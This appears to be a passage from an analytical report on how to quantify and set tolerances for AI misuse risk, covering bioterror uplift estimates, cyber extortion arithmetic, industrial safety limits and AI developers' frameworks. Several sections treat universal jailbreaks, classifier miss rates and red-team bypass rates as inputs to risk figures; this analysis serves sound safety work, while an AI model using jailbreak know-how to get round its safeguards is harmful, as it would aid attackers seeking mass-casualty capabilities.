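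The AI scenario assumes that models cross two thresholds. In a controlled trial, AI would raise the share of STEM graduates who can make an influenza virus in a laboratory within three months by 10 percentage points. It would also help graduates write attack plans that a panel of security experts rates as satisfactory. Righetti therefore raises the graduates' laboratory success rate from 1% to 11%, with smaller percentage-point increases for "others" and larger ones for PhDs. He also doubles the rate at which people without a PhD try, because a better chance of success could attract more of them. He leaves the factor for real-world obstacles unchanged. AI would help people overcome these obstacles, but many who reached this stage would be less capable than before, and he assumes the two effects roughly cancel.

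In this scenario, the annual probability of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.05%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000 (90% range: 1,200 to 305,000). If AI also helps to discover new viruses, the annual probability is 1.3%, only about a quarter higher, but expected deaths are 52,000 a year because the epidemics are much worse.

Adding the trial's full 10 points to every STEM graduate's chance of success is probably too pessimistic. The trial gives people a laboratory and pays them to continue for three months, whereas Righetti expects only about a third of real attackers who last a month to continue for three. If AI raised only those people's chances by 10 points, the average gain would be about 3 points. The true gain could be larger, because some people would succeed sooner and others would continue for longer than three months.

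The scenario has no safeguards, so a developer who wants a residual figure has to account for them. Suppose safeguards stop 90% of attackers from getting any help, so that the risk from them stays at the baseline, while the other 10% get all the help they want. The annual probability is then 0.9 × 0.15% + 0.1 × 1.05% = 0.24%. The baseline risk accounts for 0.15 percentage points of this, and the model adds the other 0.09. Safeguard tests could inform the 90% figure, which would fall towards zero if a universal jailbreak became public and stayed usable.

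### Medians that look like averages

Multiplying Righetti's 1.05% by 2.5 million deaths gives about 26,000 deaths a year, not 14,000. The difference comes from mixing two kinds of average.

A median is the middle value. A mean is the total divided by the number of possibilities, so a few very large values can pull it far above the median. Suppose an analyst thinks that the annual probability of an epidemic is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%, that deaths per epidemic are equally likely to be 100,000, 1 million or 10 million, and that the two quantities are independent. The medians are 1% and 1 million, and the median of the product is 10,000 deaths a year. The means are 3.7% and 3.7 million, and the mean of the product is about 137,000 deaths a year. Multiplying the median probability by the mean number of deaths gives 37,000, which is neither the median nor the mean of the product.

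Righetti ran thousands of simulations. Each one draws a value for every factor and multiplies them to get the expected deaths per year if those values are right. He labels his headline figures "expected deaths", but his summary chart marks the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the simulations, and he describes the baseline of about 2,000 as the median. The 14,000 is therefore the median of the simulated results rather than their mean.

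The 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, however, appears to be a mean. Righetti usually assumes a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve that becomes a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If its 5th percentile is 100,000 deaths and its 95th is 10 million, the median is 1 million and the mean is 2.7 million. Righetti gives the same mean for this range in his instructions to reviewers. Multiplying 1.05% by the median instead gives 10,500, which is much closer to 14,000 than 26,000 is.

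A risk tolerance in deaths per year would require an expected value, and neither 14,000 nor 26,000 is one. Treating the annual probability as lognormal too approximates the expected value. A lognormal distribution has a spread of σ = ln(95th percentile / 5th percentile) / 3.29, and its mean is the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2). Righetti's range of 0.15% to 12.75% gives σ = 1.35 and a mean of 2.6%.

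| Quantity | Baseline | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median annual probability, as reported | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| Median deaths per year, as reported | 2,000 | 14,000 |
| Median probability × 2.5 million deaths | 3,750 | 26,250 |
| Approximate mean deaths per year | 8,600 | 65,000 |

The last row is rough, but its values are more than four times the reported figures. Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths a year at about $100 billion, using $8.75 million per death. Using the approximate means instead, the increase would be about 56,000 deaths a year, at a cost of nearly $500 billion.

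Medians have the advantage of depending less on the worst cases. In the lognormal distribution for deaths per epidemic, 5% of epidemics kill more than 10 million people, but they account for about 40% of expected deaths. If nothing could kill more than 10 million, the mean would fall from 2.7 million to 1.7 million, while the median would fall only from 1 million to about 920,000. When analysts report a mean, they should therefore state the highest death toll they assumed was possible. They should not call a median an expected value.

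Multiplying a group's medians is also unreliable. Righetti asked six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting, to review his draft and make their own estimates. Between the baseline and the AI scenario, the experts' median annual probability tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%, but their median for deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000 a year. This can happen because the experts in the middle on probability may not be in the middle on deaths. Across all eleven reviewers, the median for deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000 a year. That is reasonably close to Righetti's own estimate, but the reviewers had already read his reasoning.

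### Estimates that count something else

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a survey of 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters. The median expert put the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists in a test on troubleshooting laboratory work.

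These probabilities are for a different event than Righetti's 0.15% and 1.05%, though they look comparable. The epidemic has to kill ten times as many people, which should make the probability lower, but it can come from any human cause, which should make it higher. Righetti suggests that his baseline may be lower than the survey's partly because he leaves out laboratory accidents.

The survey's probabilities give only a minimum for expected deaths. A 0.3% chance of more than 100,000 deaths means at least 300 expected deaths a year, and a 1.5% chance means at least 1,500. If such an epidemic killed 2.5 million people on average, the figures would be 7,500 and 37,500. So two readers who accept the same 1.5% could differ by a factor of 25 on expected deaths if they assume different average death tolls.

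Experts in the survey put the annual risk at 0.4% if safeguards were in place. This figure should be compared with the 1.25% risk without new measures in a scenario where AI enables half of all non-experts to make influenza. It should not be subtracted from 1.5%, which belongs to a different scenario. The 0.4% assumes that developers protect their models against jailbreaks and keep the weights of leading models private, and that the law requires companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. Together, these measures removed almost 90% of the increase over the baseline, so a developer can't claim all of that reduction for its own safeguards.

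Forecasts can also change when new test results come in. Most participants expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Later, a randomised trial measured how much models from mid-2025 helped people with laboratory work. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for 2028 after seeing the trial's results. They also predicted that if a future trial showed a fivefold improvement, the risk of an outbreak would only double. The risk can rise much less than laboratory skill does because other obstacles remain in the many steps between that skill and an epidemic.

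A third estimate, an informal guess, is that releasing the weights of models able to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation. This is a marginal risk with an unusually specific baseline, a world in which nobody releases such weights and closed models have good safeguards. The reasoning is that these models would raise the annual chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which killed about 30 million people, by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about 0.33 points, or some pandemics much worse than COVID-19.

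| Estimate | Counted event | Baseline or condition | Kind of number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti, 14,000 a year | Deaths in epidemics from lone-wolf attacks | AI crosses two thresholds, with no new safeguards | Median of simulated expected deaths |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 1.5% in 2028 | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | AI matches top virologists in a test | Median expert's probability |
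| Open-weight guess, 100,000 a year | Additional deaths from AI-assisted biological attacks | No such open weights, and closed models with good safeguards | Expected value |

The open-weight figure is about seven times Righetti's but only about one and a half times the approximate mean of 65,000, so its author isn't necessarily seven times as worried. Even the comparison with the mean is imperfect, because Righetti's total leaves out larger groups and includes attacks that would have happened without AI, while the open-weight figure counts only additional deaths.

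An open-weight release has no end date, so one year's figure will usually understate the consequences of publishing. If expected deaths stayed at 100,000 a year, a single decision to publish would lead to a million expected deaths over ten years, though better defences could reduce the yearly figure.

### Rare catastrophes and steady losses

A 0.1% annual chance of a pandemic that kills 30 million people has the same expected annual toll as a hazard that kills 30,000 people every year, but in almost every year there would be no pandemic deaths to record.

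With the steady hazard, officials could count the deaths each year and see whether their policies worked. If better safeguards halved the risk, there would be about 15,000 fewer deaths the following year. With the rare pandemic, the same improvement would cut the annual chance from 0.1% to 0.05%, and probably nobody would see a difference for centuries. Even 50 years without such a pandemic would be weak evidence that the risk was low, because the chance of that is 95% if the annual risk is 0.1% and still 61% if it is 1%.

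A developer or government can preserve this information by stating the chance of exceeding several levels of harm alongside the expected toll. Under Righetti's AI scenario, with the lognormal distribution for deaths, the annual chance of an epidemic is about 1 in 95. The chance of one that kills more than 1 million people is about 1 in 190, and for more than 10 million it is about 1 in 1,900. These chances can't be calculated from an average of 14,000 or 65,000 deaths a year alone. A hospital planner might prepare for an epidemic of any size, while a government deciding how much vaccine capacity to keep in reserve might care more about one that kills over 10 million.

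### When the average can be observed

Most cyber misuse is closer to the steady hazard. Risk modellers can use the same product of frequency, chance of success and harm, but break each part down further. Frequency is the number of attackers multiplied by the attempts each one makes per year. To get the chance of success, modellers multiply the chances of completing each necessary step, such as getting into a network and then moving through it. Harm is usually measured in dollars.

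Suppose 200 criminal groups each make 50 attempts a year to extort a company. An attempt has four steps, each with a 40% chance of success, and a successful attack costs the victim $500,000.

| | Without AI | AI helps with each step | AI also attracts more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 10,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Chance of completing each step | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of success per attempt | 2.6% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
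| Successful attacks per year | 256 | 625 | 938 |
| Expected annual losses | $128 million | $313 million | $469 million |

Modest improvements in each step multiply, so together they more than double the losses. If attacks were independent, a typical year without AI would have between about 225 and 287 of them, so a rise to 625 would be obvious within a year. Investigators would still have to work out how many of the attackers had used AI, and many victims never report an attack. Better reporting could reduce these gaps in the records, but there are hardly any engineered epidemics to record.

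A single cyber attack that shut down a power grid, however, would be as hard to observe in advance as an epidemic. Averaging it with thousands of extortion cases would hide it, so the two kinds of attack need separate estimates.

Dollar losses also can't be added to deaths without assigning a dollar value to a life. The $128 million is equivalent to about 15 deaths a year at Righetti's value of $8.75 million per life, or about 43 at $3 million, which he mentions as defensible for the whole world. Anyone who combines bio and cyber risks into one annual figure has to choose a value and should state it.

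### Building the figure up or asking for it directly

To estimate how AI changes each step of a cyber attack, modellers can ask experts narrow questions, such as how likely a certain type of attacker is to complete one step against a certain type of target with help from a model that can solve hacking exercises of a given difficulty. They then multiply the answers. One objection is that it would be better to show the experts the model and ask directly how much damage it will do in a year.

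The objection has force because multiplication usually treats the factors as independent, and in cyber crime they often aren't. If AI makes attacks more profitable, more criminals will attempt them. If losses rise, companies will spend more on defence, and the easiest targets will run out. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix their own vulnerabilities first. An expert asked for the total can allow for all of this, while a fixed formula covers only what its designer included. And if experts agree on every step but disagree about the total, they disagree about the formula, and multiplying their answers hides that disagreement.

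The case for narrow questions is that experts find them easier to answer and are more likely to have the same situation in mind. Two people asked to estimate total annual damage may imagine different attackers, targets and responses. A formula also shows where the risk comes from. A developer couldn't tell from a single total whether to work on the step that AI makes easiest or on discouraging new attackers.

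Righetti's review used both methods. His eleven reviewers estimated each factor, saw the total implied by the model, and then gave an overall estimate that could differ from it. Several did differ, though the model was a good approximation for the group as a whole. This only weakly supports the formula, because the reviewers had seen its result before giving their overall estimates. One reviewer complained that the process seemed to compound errors and that they lost track of what they thought. A fairer test would be to ask one group for the total and another for the factors, without showing either group the other's answers. For cyber crime, a few years of loss data could then show which group came closer, but for epidemics there may never be enough events to tell.

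## Finding the unit in which a tolerance is written

An annual estimate helps with a decision only if it can be compared with a tolerance in the same unit. Regulators of aviation and nuclear power specify a tolerance as an event, a denominator and a number, so an engineer can check whether an estimate is comparable before asking whether it is low enough. AI developers mostly specify tolerances in other ways.

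### One in a billion per flight-hour

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects tolerances from several industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The table converts this limit into other units, using round numbers for the hours flown.

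| Unit | Flight-hours assumed | Highest chance or frequency allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Flight-hour | 1 | 1 in 1 billion |
| Flight | 2 | 1 in 500 million |
| One aircraft's working life | 60,000 | 1 in 17,000 |
| One year of flying worldwide | 100 million | 0.1 a year, or once in ten years |

The limit applies separately to each *failure condition*, such as the loss of all flight controls, rather than to crashes as a whole. Regulators started from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight-hours and attributed a tenth of those accidents to aircraft systems. They divided the resulting rate, one in 10 million, among an assumed 100 catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft, which gave one in a billion for each. If every condition were exactly at its limit, 100 million flight-hours a year would produce about ten catastrophic failures annually, compared with one every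 ten years from a single condition. Someone who applied "one in a billion" to a whole AI model would therefore be using a limit designed for one of about a hundred ways to fail.

Scope has the same effect on risk limits for rocket launches. US regulators used to set separate limits of 30 in a million each for harm from debris, toxic releases and blast. They later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. Koessler and colleagues point out that the total allowed barely changed, even though the new figure looks more than three times as lenient.

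In UK nuclear regulation, the risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in 1,000,000 a year. Koessler and colleagues give both figures "per plant-year". Each figure refers to the chance that one particular person dies in a year because of one plant, though a reader could mistake it for the chance that the plant kills anybody. If 10,000 neighbours each faced a risk of 1 in 10,000, the plant would kill one of them a year on average.

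Between the two limits, the operator must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. This usually means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. An estimate of 1 in 100,000 a year therefore neither passes nor fails automatically.

### The risk to one person and the risk of many deaths

The UK nuclear limits concern *individual risk*, one person's chance of dying in a year. *Societal risk* is how often a single event kills at least a given number of people. Regulators often set limits for both, because a hazard can meet one limit and exceed the other.

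Suppose 10,000 people live near a plant. In one version, small accidents kill one of them each year. In the other, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills everyone, and otherwise nobody dies. In both versions, each resident's individual risk is 1 in 10,000 a year and the expected number of deaths is one a year, so only a societal limit distinguishes them.

An F-N curve shows societal risk across the full range of death tolls. It plots F, the yearly frequency of events that kill N or more people, against N. To draw the curve, an analyst lists the possible accidents with their frequencies and death tolls, then, for each value of N, adds up the frequencies of the accidents that kill at least N people. The regulator draws a limit line on the same graph, and the hazard fails the test if its curve rises above the line at any point.

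The slope of the line shows how strongly the regulator wants to avoid large accidents. The Dutch nuclear limit is 10⁻⁵/N² a year for accidents that kill 10 × N people, so accidents that kill ten times as many people must be 100 times as rare. (Koessler and colleagues call this an exponential decrease, but it follows an inverse square.) The table compares this limit with a line on which such accidents need only be ten times as rare. It uses an invented plant whose possible accidents kill 10, 100 or 1,000 people, with frequencies of 5, 0.05 and 0.02 per million years, respectively.

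| Deaths in one event | Plant's frequency per million years | Dutch limit | Limit falling in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 5.07 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 or more | 0.07 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1,000 or more | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

The plant meets the proportional limit at every death toll. It meets the Dutch limit at 10 and 100 deaths but fails it at 1,000, where accidents are 20 times as frequent as the limit allows. Its expected toll is 75 deaths per million years, but a reader couldn't tell from that figure alone which limit it breaks.

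Regulators agree much more on individual risk than on societal risk. Many use 1 in a million a year for an individual. For an event that kills 1,000 people, a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues found acceptable frequencies ranging from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. The most lenient figure comes from UK rules on transporting dangerous substances, and the strictest from Swiss rules on fixed installations and tunnels. A limit on one tunnel should be much stricter than a limit on a whole transport network, because a country has many tunnels, so the gap doesn't show that Swiss regulators are 100,000 times as cautious.

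The distinction matters a great deal for AI misuse because it could affect people anywhere. Righetti's first AI scenario adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Spread over 8.2 billion people, that is an individual risk of about 1.5 in a million a year, only slightly above the UK's "broadly acceptable" level. But the same scenario has an annual chance of about 1 in 95 of an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. That is about 100 times the limit in the UK transport rules, which treat a chance above 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable even for an event that kills 1,000. Neither limit was designed for a worldwide hazard, so these comparisons don't settle whether the risk is tolerable, but they show that a developer could make the risk look almost negligible by choosing an individual limit.

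### Failures per demand and failures per hour

IEC 61508, the international standard for automatic safety systems, uses two denominators, depending on how often the system has to act. It covers safety functions, such as closing a valve when pressure gets too high, and calls each occasion that requires one a *demand*. If demands come no more than once a year, engineers rate the function by its average probability of failure per demand. If they come more often, or the function works continuously, engineers rate it by dangerous failures per hour. The ratings fall into four safety integrity levels.

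| Safety integrity level | Low demand: failures per demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

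A function that fails once in 1,000 demands will fail once in 1,000 years if it faces one demand a year. If the same function faces one demand an hour, it will fail once in 1,000 hours, or about every six weeks.

An AI classifier resembles a high-demand function. Suppose a service handles a billion queries a day and 1 in 100,000 is harmful. The classifier receives 10,000 demands a day, or about 417 an hour. If it misses 1 in 1,000, it lets through ten harmful queries a day. Even at 1 in 100,000, the best figure in the low-demand column, it would let one through every ten days. To keep misses to one per 10 million hours, it could miss only about 1 harmful query in 4 billion. Most misses lead to no serious harm, so a developer may not need a rate that low. But it shouldn't call a per-query figure excellent by comparing it with a standard for equipment that acts once a year.

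Counting an attacker's whole project as one demand greatly reduces the number of demands, but the 20 attempts a year in the earlier example are still too many for the low-demand column.

The standard is also useful for thinking about universal jailbreaks. A valve may stick without anybody noticing until the next test or emergency. If such faults appear at a rate of λ per year and engineers test the valve every T years, a fault goes unnoticed for T/2 years on average, so the probability of failure on demand is roughly λT/2. With one fault per 100 years and a yearly test, that is 1 in 200. Monthly testing reduces it to 1 in 2,400, although the valve sticks just as often.

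Once a universal jailbreak is public, the safeguards keep failing until somebody finds and fixes the problem. If two appear each year and each works for 18 days, attackers have one available for about 10% of the year. Halving the time each one works halves that share, even if the classifier's measured miss rate stays the same.

The analogy is limited, however, because attackers look for requests that the classifier misses and can repeat one that works, whereas high pressure arises regardless of whether a valve is stuck. IEC 61508 treats design faults, including software faults, differently from random hardware failures. Engineers control design faults mainly through how they design and check the system, because the same conditions trigger the same fault every time. A classifier's weaknesses are mostly of this kind, so a developer can borrow the distinction between demands and hours but can't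 claim a safety integrity level from a miss rate.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI developers write tolerances like those used in older industries. They distinguish a *risk threshold*, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm, from a *capability threshold*, a level of ability at which a developer must add safety measures. A risk threshold might be that a model must not raise the chance of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a given number of percentage points. A capability threshold might be the ability to guide a novice through making a known virus.

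One recommendation is to use a risk threshold to help set a capability threshold. A developer would decide how much risk is acceptable, model the steps from a capability to harm, and find the capability level at which the risk would exceed that limit. It would then make most of its decisions by testing for that capability.

Suppose a regulator allows AI to add at most 0.1 percentage points to the annual probability of an epidemic. In the first AI scenario of Righetti's model, AI without safeguards adds 0.9 points, so an AI model with those capabilities would need safeguards that remove about 89% of the added risk. The regulator would then know which capabilities trigger the requirement and what standard the safeguards must meet.

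Righetti's ranges are very wide. At their upper ends, AI adds about 11 points, and the safeguards would have to remove about 99% of that. At their lower ends, AI adds 0.13 points, and removing about a quarter would be enough. Subtracting one range's end from another's is crude, but the gap between these results shows why Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them, though they would rely on the thresholds more if estimates improved.

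The case for capability thresholds is mainly practical. A developer can test a model's abilities before launch, whereas estimating risk also requires knowing how many attackers there are, what they can do and how well society is prepared. Governments hold much of that information. Developers also have an incentive to estimate the risk as low when a launch depends on the result, and the uncertainty gives them plenty of room to do so. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate each step of an attack, so that no assessor controls the final figure.

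Capability thresholds can also prompt a quick response. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI treats a model as having critical cyber capabilities if it can find unknown vulnerabilities in secure systems on its own, or carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. When early tests of Astra couldn't rule this out, OpenAI paused the Astra work that didn't meet its stricter security requirements. It didn't first have to agree on a number of attackers or an expected loss.

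A capability threshold doesn't specify the number of attackers, the period or the amount of harm. Two thresholds can sound equally serious but correspond to very different risks, so a developer may spend too much on one danger and too little on another. Risk thresholds could express both dangers in the same unit. Koessler and colleagues found that developers tended to consider whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely that was, which can make thresholds too strict or too lenient.

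As the Claude Mythos Preview example showed, a developer can't tell how much risk remains after safeguards just from knowing that a model has crossed a capability threshold. To judge whether the safeguards are good enough, the developer needs either a risk threshold or a measurable safeguard standard derived from one.

Anyone who writes a risk threshold for AI also has to choose a time period. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months would fit the business year, but note that making a biological weapon may take several years, so harm from a model released this year could come after the 12 months end. An annual limit avoids this problem if it covers attacks that happen in a given year, no matter when the attackers started.

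### What AI frameworks and laws specify

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable. They could define the thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or other factors, so a company could keep the promise without stating a probability.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies from 0% to 100% against 65 criteria drawn from older high-risk industries. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. No company expressed its tolerance as a combination of severity and probability, and none scored above 10% on that criterion.

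Several companies stated only part of a tolerance, specifying the harm but not how likely it would have to be before the risk became unacceptable. xAI set a level of "more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damages" from certain kinds of attack. Meta listed catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from fraud and scams. OpenAI defined severe harm by deaths, injuries and economic damage. Google DeepMind tied its thresholds to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but defined neither "heightened risk" nor "severe harm".

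Stelling and colleagues assessed only published commitments, so a company with good unpublished practices would score badly. They also chose a benchmark that they call aspirational, and Anthropic's score is for a framework that it replaced in February 2026. The finding about missing probabilities is more reliable than the rankings, because it depends much less on how the assessors weighted their criteria.

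They also found no measurable thresholds for safeguards against misuse, and gave "jailbreak success rate must be <1%" as an example of what one could look like. That example still needs a denominator, because a company could meet or miss the threshold with the same test results, depending on what it counted. In Anthropic's February 2025 challenge, the rate was 1 in 75,000 chats, which would easily meet the threshold. Among participants who had passed at least one question, the rate was 1 in 85, or 1.2%, which would not.

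Governments have started to give these frameworks legal force. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which commits them to give the EU AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The code calls for risk tiers defined by model capabilities and allows developers to add risk estimates, but it sets no maximum probability of harm.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish their frameworks. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition specifies the event clearly and its severity numerically, but "material" could mean 1 in 100 to one reader and 1 in a million to another. A developer faces fines of up to $1 million for violating its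 own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. A numerical tolerance would make some violations easier to establish, which may be one reason companies avoid stating one.

| Source of the threshold | Severity | Probability | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK nuclear limits | Death of one member of the public | 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 | Year |
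| xAI's framework | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion | None | None |
| OpenAI's framework | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | None | None |
| EU code of practice | Tiers based on capabilities | No maximum | None |
| California's act | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion, in one incident | "Material" | None |

OpenAI's more recent documents follow the law's wording. In May, OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document explaining how its practices align with the California act and the EU code. The framework's definition of systemic risk includes "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", which combines the act's description of likelihood with OpenAI's own level of severity.

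In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its main framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes newer procedures, including safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and a safety review before a model moves to its next stage. Reviewers ask whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. Unlike a capability threshold alone, this review takes safeguards into account, but reviewers could still disagree about what "sufficient" means.

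Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report contains probabilities, as the section on model releases described, but they are estimates of how large certain risks are. A developer can publish an estimate without committing to any limit.

### An annual loss and a definition of severe harm

The lack of a time period can cause trouble even for a careful analyst. Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths a year in the first AI scenario at about $100 billion a year, and concludes in the summary that the scenario would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, "of $100B". The report's conclusion quotes the definition more fully, as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage of "hundreds of billions of dollars", which is at least twice the figure in the summary.

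The units also differ. The $100 billion is an expected annual loss, whereas OpenAI's definition, as Righetti quotes it, includes no probability or time period, so a reader has to work out whether the definition describes one event or a yearly average.

The wording favours reading the definition as being about a single event, because it refers to outcomes (people killed and damage done) and doesn't mention expected values. The 2023 version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, supports the same reading. It defined catastrophic risk as "any risk which could result in" hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severe harm to many people, which describes how bad the outcome might be but not how often it happens. Stelling and colleagues also list "instantaneous or irremediable" among OpenAI's criteria for deciding which risks to track. A sudden event fits that description much better than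 an average does, although a slow, irreversible harm would fit it too.

The two readings give different results for Righetti's scenario.

| | One event | Yearly average |
|---|---|---|
| What the analyst compares | The harm if an epidemic happens | The expected harm that AI adds each year |
| Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | 2.5 million deaths on average, so met | 12,000 additional deaths, so met |
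| Hundreds of billions of dollars | About $22 trillion, so met | About $100 billion, so not met |
| Effect of safeguards that remove 90% of the added risk | None | About 1,200 additional deaths, or $10 billion |

If the definition describes one event, Righetti's conclusion is right but doesn't depend on the $100 billion, because every epidemic in the model kills at least 10,000 people. The definition would be met even if the annual probability were one in a billion, and even in the baseline, where AI has made no further progress.

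If the definition describes a yearly average, the scenario's deaths meet it but its dollar figure does not. The dollar result depends on which average the analyst uses, because the earlier figure of nearly $500 billion a year, based on approximate means, would meet the definition. Righetti's second scenario, in which AI also helps to discover viruses, adds about $440 billion a year and meets the definition without a switch to approximate means.

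It's also doubtful that the dollar figures measure economic damage. They are the number of deaths multiplied by a value per life, and they leave out lost output and other economic harm. OpenAI's definition covers deaths separately, so converting them to dollars and comparing the result with its economic figure wrongly treats deaths as economic damage.

None of this undermines Righetti's broader conclusion that the scenario would justify targeted safeguards. Neither reading gives a tolerance, though. Under the one-event reading, safeguards that removed 99% of the added risk would not change the result, because an epidemic would be just as deadly if it happened. Safeguards would change the result under the yearly reading, but that reading requires that OpenAI set an annual limit, and nothing in the wording suggests it did.

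Righetti makes a second comparison that avoids the problem. The UK's National Risk Register places hazards on a grid of likelihood and impact. The AI scenario makes a deliberate epidemic more likely but doesn't change its severity, so better safeguards would move the epidemic back towards its original position on the grid.

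## Converting one risk through all four units and comparing it with a tolerance

The following example is invented. It covers one model that is available for exactly one year, so its risk per release and its risk per year are the same. Each attacker works alone.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Attackers | 50 a year |
| Queries per attacker | 2,000 |
| Bypass rate | 5 per million attacker queries |
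| Chance that an attacker with a bypass causes a mass-casualty event that would not otherwise have happened | 1% |
| Deaths per event | 1 million |
| Queries of any kind | 1 billion a day |

Only the bypass rate is close to a measured value. Cunningham and colleagues recorded one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 red-team queries, or about 5 per million. The other inputs are round numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

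In this example, an attacker who finds a bypass can reuse it for the whole project. The 1% covers everything that still has to go right for the attacker after that. It excludes events that would have happened without the model, so the results for the event are marginal risks.

### From a bypass to expected deaths

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker queries a year | 50 × 2,000 | 100,000 |
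| Expected bypasses a year | 100,000 × 5 per million | 0.5 |
| Queries of any kind a year | 1 billion × 365 | 365 billion |
| Bypasses per query of any kind | 0.5 ÷ 365 billion | 1.4 in a trillion |
| Chance that one attacker finds a bypass | 1 − (1 − 0.000005)^2,000 | 1% |
| Chance that at least one attacker does so during the release | 1 − (1 − 0.000005)^100,000 | 39% |
| Chance that one attacker causes an event | 1% × 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
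| Expected events a year | 50 × 1 in 10,000 | 0.005 |
| Expected deaths a year | 0.005 × 1 million | 5,000 |

The chance of at least one bypass is 39% rather than 50% because some years have two or more. Events are so rare that the chance of at least one in a year is also about 0.5%, or 1 in 200.

A developer could truthfully describe the bypass risk as 1.4 in a trillion per query of any kind, 5 in a million per attacker query, 1% per attacker or 39% per release.

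### One limit compared with five figures

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends stating a tolerance as a probability and a severity per unit of time. Suppose a regulator accordingly allows the model to add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an event that kills a million people. The model in the example adds a 1 in 200 chance per year, which is 50 times the limit.

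If someone quotes the limit as "1 in 10,000" without "per year", a reader could compare it with the wrong figure. The fourth column of the table shows the result of that mistake. The last column shows the correct limit for each unit, which is the yearly limit divided by the number of those units in the year.

| Unit | Number in the year | Chance of an event per unit | Compared with an unconverted 1 in 10,000 | Limit converted to this unit |
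|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query of any kind | 365 billion | 1.4 in 100 trillion | 7 billion times smaller | 2.7 in 10 quadrillion |
| Attacker query | 100,000 | 5 in 100 million | 2,000 times smaller | 1 in 1 billion |
| Attacker | 50 | 1 in 10,000 | Equal | 1 in 500,000 |
| Three-month release | 4 | 1 in 800 | 12.5 times larger | 1 in 40,000 |
| Year, or one-year release | 1 | 1 in 200 | 50 times larger | 1 in 10,000 |

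With the converted limit, the risk is 50 times too high in every row. The per-attacker row is the easiest to get wrong because its risk figure exactly equals the unconverted limit, so the model appears to just meet the limit.

This mistake is easy to make with real frameworks. Stelling and colleagues quote a passage in which xAI applies heightened safeguards to prompts that pose a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The passage attaches the risk to a single request. In the example, one attacker query has a 5 in 100 million chance of leading to a million deaths. Many people would call that trivial, but few would say the same of the 1 in 200 chance from all 100,000 attacker queries together. Stelling and colleagues object that xAI needs to define "non-trivial", and the definition would have to include a denominator.

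### Spreading the risk over 8.2 billion people

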